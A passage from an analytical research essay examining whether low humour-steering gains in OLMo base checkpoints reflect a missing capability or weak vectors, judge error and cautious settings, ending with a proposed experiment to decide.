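| 2.97 trillion | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| 5.93 trillion | 19.0 | 30.4 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
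| 6.03 trillion | 10.7 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 5.7 |
| 6.08 trillion (final) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

A dash means there was no vector, because the text was incoherent or no coherent answer expressed the trait. Vectors for three of the traits appear at 12.6 billion tokens, within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining. The directions may exist earlier, since the method can find them only once the model writes coherent text that shows the trait.

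From then on the traits developed differently. Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that "evil" reached its ceiling by about 12 billion tokens, but in their figures this happened a little later, with a gain of 9.7 at 12.6 billion tokens, 20.4 at 29.4 billion, and between 10 and 20 afterwards. "Impolite" kept gaining for trillions of tokens. Humour first yielded a vector at 21 billion tokens but yielded none at 37.7 billion. Its gain averaged 2.2 points over the nine vectors up to 1.25 trillion tokens and 7.0 over the last four.

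Individual values in these curves are noisy. The gain for sycophancy fell from 36.2 to 16.2 between the last two checkpoints, which are less than 1 percent of pretraining apart. The paper reports a gain of 16.5 for the evil vector in the final base model in this experiment, but 11.2 in another with apparently the same settings. Both differences are at least as large as the gain for humour. Still, the final humour gain is statistically significant and random vectors had almost no effect, so the humour vector probably makes the text slightly more humorous.

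An average gain of 5 points could come from a few very funny answers or many faintly playful ones. If a joke scores 80 and a serious answer scores 0, one extra joke in every 15 answers would be enough.

Pass rates generally rose during pretraining, but steering gains did not rise with them. The evil vector was about as strong at 29.4 billion tokens as at 5.93 trillion. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a precondition for building a vector, not a measure of how well it will work. This makes sense, because a few good answers may be enough to find a direction even if the model rarely produces them. So a low pass rate for humour doesn't by itself explain the low gain.

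### Whether the score could register the humour

The 64-token limit leaves little room for a joke. Two published examples come from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. Asked how a refrigerator keeps things cold, the steered model wrote a muddled exchange about whether a freezer is really called a freezer, in which the narrator "thought for sure it was a joke". That answer scored 39.6 for humour. The other example, which scored 38.5, traces the internet to a well-known troll named Squid, founder of "Squid's Playhouse", later "Squid's World", and breaks off partway through the name of Squid's online game.

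Both texts seem to be attempts at comedy, and the cut-off may have removed the second one's best line. They are probably far funnier than the typical steered answer at that checkpoint, where the mean gain was only 1.2 points and not significant. They come from the first 0.34 percent of pretraining, so they are very weak evidence of what the finished base model can do.

The judge and the human raters also agreed least often on humour. One rater agreed with the judge on 26 of 30 pairs (87 percent) and the other on 79 of 92 (86 percent), compared with 90 to 97 percent for the other traits. This is a bit worrying because the pairs were clear-cut, with one answer scored below 20 and the other above 70.

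Judge error can't explain the whole result, though. Suppose the judge swaps the funny and the serious answer in 14 percent of cases. It would then register 86 − 14 = 72 percent of the true difference, so a measured gain of 5.3 points would correspond to a true gain of about 7. A true gain of 20 would show up as about 14. The calculation doesn't cover mildly humorous answers, where the judge may be less accurate.

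Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, give a reason to expect this. They tried several language models as judges of jokes and found that none was reliable by default. The judges' absolute scores tended to bunch together, which made good and bad jokes hard to tell apart. They had more success with a judge that compared two jokes on the same topic and named the comic devices in each. If GPT-4.1-mini also bunches its scores, a modest improvement might not show up on the 0 to 100 scale.

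### Whether the vector pointed toward humour

The early humour vectors probably came from very few answers. The checkpoint at 37.7 billion tokens yielded no vector. If that was because none of its 100 continuations passed, its true pass rate was most likely below 3 percent, since a 3 percent rate would leave no passes only about one time in twenty. The checkpoints on either side may therefore have had only a handful of usable answers.

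If random variation is five times as long as the trait direction, the earlier noise formula gives a vector from three pairs a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with the true direction, and a vector from 50 pairs about 0.82. Some of the growth in humour over pretraining could therefore come from cleaner vectors instead of better jokes. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the later checkpoints if more answers passed at those checkpoints.

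The prompt may have been a bigger problem. In the humorous description, Alex treats the world as "a vast archive of setups waiting for punchlines". A base model can plausibly continue this by writing that Alex gave a witty answer and everyone laughed, without including the answer. If the judge passes such continuations, the vector will partly represent prose about funny people, and adding it would produce more of that prose without any jokes.

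Jokes seem more natural in conversation transcripts and collections of one-liners. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried dialogue and narration only for "evil", where dialogue had a lower pass rate than the character description. Nobody has checked whether humour behaves differently.

### Whether the push was strong enough

In OLMo's base checkpoints, the humour vector was added at layer 20 with a coefficient of 0.3, while the other three traits used layer 16 and 0.5. The push toward humour was therefore 40 percent smaller relative to a typical activation. If gain were proportional to strength, a coefficient of 0.5 would raise the humour gain from 5.3 to about 8.8, still well below the gain for "evil". But gain often grows faster than strength. When Feng and colleagues doubled the coefficient for "nervous" in their Qwen model, the gain rose from 33 points to 84.

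Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose their coefficients to keep the text coherent, so 0.3 may already have been close to the limit for humour. The paper doesn't report how coherent the steered humorous text was, or what happened at other layers and strengths, so we can't tell whether another setting would have produced a gain larger than 5.3.

One result for "impolite" suggests that the choice of settings matters. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo, the model's own "impolite" vector produced a gain of only 2.5 points at layer 16 with a coefficient of 0.5. A vector from the final base checkpoint, applied to the same model at layer 20 with a coefficient of 0.75, produced a gain of 20.0 points. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model could no longer be steered toward rudeness.

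Humour steering can also depend on where the vector is added, as Izawa and colleagues found when they steered three attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of the residual stream. OLMo may lack such heads, or they may be harder to find, but steering the residual stream at one layer is a weak test of what a model can do.

### Why humour rose after instruction tuning

Assistant training can't have suppressed humour in the base model. But the humour gain fell from 8.9 to 5.3 points over the last part of pretraining, when developers sometimes add instruction-style data. The gain for "evil" fell during the same period and then mostly recovered, so the drop in humour may be noise.

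Moskvoretskii and colleagues built a new vector at each training stage. The humour gain rose to 23.3 points after instruction tuning, then fell to 11.0 after preference training and 8.6 after reinforcement learning. They attribute the rise to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models.

That explanation conflicts with the researchers' account of the base model. If humour responded better mainly because they could build a better vector, then a poor vector was also lowering the base model's score, and there is less reason to assume that the model lacked competence. Both explanations could be partly right, but we can't use the low base score as evidence of missing competence without first estimating how much the vector contributed to it.

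Their transfer experiments help with this, because they also applied the vector from the final base checkpoint to the instruction-tuned model. All three gains below used layer 20 and a coefficient of 0.3:

| Humour vector built from | Gain in the base model | Gain in the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Instruction-tuned model | Not tested | 23.3 |

The base model's vector works about as badly in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model. Replacing it with the instruction-tuned model's own vector adds 16.9 points, with the model, test questions, layer and relative strength unchanged. So nearly all of the rise from 5.3 to 23.3 depends on the new vector, as the easier-extraction account predicts.

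This doesn't yet prove that the base model's vector was bad for the base model. Instruction tuning may have changed which direction produces humour. Something similar may have happened with sycophancy, where the base model's vector added 16.2 points in the base model but only 9.8 in the instruction-tuned model, whose own vector added 41.5. Instruction tuning might also have taught the model to joke when a user asks a question. Applying the instruction-tuned model's humour vector to the base model would help a lot to distinguish these possibilities, but it is the only combination missing from the table.

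### How well small models write jokes

The claim of missing competence would be more plausible if other models of this size also struggled with humour. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra had nine models write jokes for two sets of prompts, one of news headlines and one that mixed headlines with everyday situations, plain facts and abstract concepts. A judge model compared the jokes in pairs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came last on both sets, winning 6.5 and 5.9 percent of its comparisons. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, because Llama 3.3 70B came second to last, with 21.8 and 24.9 percent.

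These win rates don't show that the 7-billion-parameter model can't be funny. Its opponents included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model that ranks last of nine may still be funny sometimes. The judge's comments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model are more useful for diagnosing what goes wrong. When it lost, the most common faults were clichés and weak punchlines, so it was writing recognisable jokes that weren't very good.

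Izawa and colleagues reached an average humour score of 60.7 with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model can therefore pass a threshold of 50 on a trait rubric and still lose almost every comparison of joke quality, presumably because a playful manner also raises the rubric score. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use that kind of rubric, since their definition of "humorous" covers jokes, wordplay, comic observations and a playful tone.

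This makes their result more surprising. A base model with seven billion parameters, trained on six trillion tokens of human writing, is more likely to be able to manage a playful tone than to write good jokes. So if the judge applied the definition as written, poor joke-writing alone doesn't explain the low score.

Fine-tuning can make a small model much better at writing jokes. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had two larger models imitate comic types, such as a cynic and an absurdist, and write 24 candidate jokes for each headline or pair of words. A judge model picked the best ten, and a model with seven billion parameters was trained on the resulting 12,000 jokes. The fine-tuned model came third of 15 on the mixed set of prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

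A seven-billion-parameter model can therefore store a good deal of joke-writing skill. The result doesn't show that the model had this skill before training, because 12,000 jokes written by stronger models could easily have taught it. The ranking may also overstate how funny the model is, since the main judge of the final contest also selected the training jokes. This is less of a concern because a second judge model produced a similar ranking.

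People were much less decisive. Three human raters all agreed on only 31.7 percent of 60 pairs of jokes, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The judge matched the human consensus on 35 of the 60 pairs (58.3 percent), which is not significantly better than a coin toss, although Ajayi and Mitra call it well above chance. The raters were choosing between two fairly good jokes, which is much harder than telling a joke from a serious answer, so their low agreement mainly limits what we can conclude from the ranking about small differences in quality.

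### Weighing the explanations

The best evidence for a capability limit is that humour also fails when it is prompted. Steering alone doesn't clearly separate humour from the other traits, because even "evil" averaged less than 20 when Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the final base model, far below a threshold of 50. But when they prompted for "evil" with a character description, 72 percent of the pairs passed the filter. Humour had a lower pass rate than "evil" and sycophancy, which had the highest rates in the final base checkpoint.

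The failed prompt and the failed vector aren't independent. The researchers built the vector from the prompted answers, and both tests used the same story format, judge and 64-token limit. A fault in any of these would lower both results, so the two failures together provide only a little more evidence than one.

The Apertus results are a more direct reason for doubt. Its pass rate for humour was very low until the last checkpoints, yet Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that it responded better to humour steering than OLMo did. So a base model can fail to be funny under this prompt and still have a working humour direction. The comparison is less useful because the paper shows the Apertus humour results only in a chart and doesn't list the layer or coefficient. Apertus was also trained on about two and a half times as much text as OLMo, so it may have acquired an ability that OLMo lacks.

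The 53-trait audit is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since Zeng and colleagues found that no generic trait, including humour, was intractable in Qwen3-8B. But that model had already had assistant training, so the result doesn't show that OLMo could express humour before instruction tuning.

The slow rise of humour during pretraining is consistent with humour being a skill, but also with later checkpoints supplying more usable answers for building the vector. Plotting the humour gain against the number of answers behind each vector would help distinguish these explanations, as would rebuilding every vector from the same number of answers.

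On this evidence, a weak humour vector applied at a cautious setting explains most of the low gain better than a complete lack of the trait does. The base model can probably write playfully, but the results for other small models make it doubtful that it can reliably write a good joke. Moskvoretskii and colleagues may therefore be right that OLMo lacks some comic ability, even though their steering result doesn't establish it.

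### An experiment that would decide

The experiment should measure attempts at humour separately from successes. For any method of eliciting humour,

P(funny) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

A bad vector or a confusing prompt mainly lowers how often the model attempts a joke, because the model doesn't recognise that one is called for. Missing skill mainly lowers the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose one method produces 240 attempts in 300 answers, of which 12 succeed, and another produces 15 attempts, of which 9 succeed. The overall success rates are similar, at 4 and 3 percent, so a single trait score would hide the fact that only 5 percent of the first method's attempts succeed, compared with 60 percent of the second's.

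The easiest first step is to fill in the combination missing from the transfer table by applying the humour vector from the instruction-tuned OLMo to the final base model. Doing the same with the "evil" vector would provide a control, since the change from chat to story format might make any vector fail.

The next step is to sweep the full range of layers and strengths in the base model for both humour vectors and the "impolite" vector, then compare their best scores at matched coherence.

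The prompts should then make it as easy as possible for a base model to recognise what to write. One version could be a numbered list of headlines, each followed by a one-line joke, with the last joke missing. Another could be a conversation between witty friends. Five examples on topics outside the test are probably enough to set the pattern.

The choice of examples may matter a lot. When Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned their humour model further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1,083.9 to 653.1. By their rating formula, the new version would beat the old one only about 8 percent of the time. They think the jokes depended on live delivery and didn't work as written text. A few badly chosen examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, but they could still make a capable model look unfunny.

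For each prompt format, the researcher should collect 300 answers of up to 256 tokens and score each one both in full and cut off at 64 tokens. People should read the answers the judge passes, as well as a random sample of those it rejects, to find jokes it missed.

They also need to check whether the jokes are new. Ajayi and Mitra cite a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting in which 90 percent of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25 templates. A base model that has memorised a joke about atoms can repeat it without comic skill. Prompts based on recent headlines make this much less likely, especially if the events happened after the model's training data ended.

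Human raters should say whether each text is trying to be funny and, if so, how funny it is. Rating other qualities as well would help explain the failures. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), which covers the Japanese comedy game Oogiri, people rated answers for novelty, clarity, relevance, intelligence and empathy as well as overall funniness. A clear but unoriginal joke has a different problem from one that nobody can follow. Including serious texts and jokes written by people gives the raters something to compare the model's texts with.

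Because people disagree about humour, each joke needs several raters. If the scores of two raters have a correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.4, three raters give a reliability of 0.67 and ten give 0.87. Having ten people rate 100 answers is probably better than having three people rate 300.

The possible results would mean quite different things:

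| Result in the base model | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The instruction-tuned model's vector makes the answers much more humorous | The base model's own vector was the main problem |
| That vector fails, but the "evil" vector from the same model works | The humour direction changed during instruction tuning, or the base model lacks the ability |
| The original vector works at another layer or strength, with coherent text | The original setting was the problem |
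| Full answers score much higher than the same answers cut at 64 tokens | The length limit hid part of the humour |
| Example jokes lead to original jokes on new topics, with a mean score above 50 | The model has no capability limit for humour by that judge's standard |
| People find good jokes only among hundreds of answers | The model has some of the skill but can't use it reliably |
| Every method produces many attempts and hardly any successes | The model probably can't write good jokes |
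| Every method produces few attempts | The elicitation is still failing, so the model's skill remains unknown |

Several of these could happen together. For example, the instruction-tuned model's vector might raise the base model's humour score by 20 points while human raters find the answers playful but not at all funny. In that case, the base model can adopt a humorous manner, and the low steering gain came from its own vector, but the model could still be very bad at being funny.

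Running the same tests on a larger base model from the same family would help to interpret a failure. If the larger model writes good jokes under the same prompts and the smaller one produces only failed attempts, the procedure works and the smaller model is probably the problem. "Impolite" should succeed in both models, or the comparison provides little evidence about humour in particular. If the larger model also fails, the two might share a limit, since even Llama 3.3 70B did badly in the joke contest. The researcher would then need to test a model that people already find funny, with the same prompts and raters, to show that the experiment can detect good jokes.
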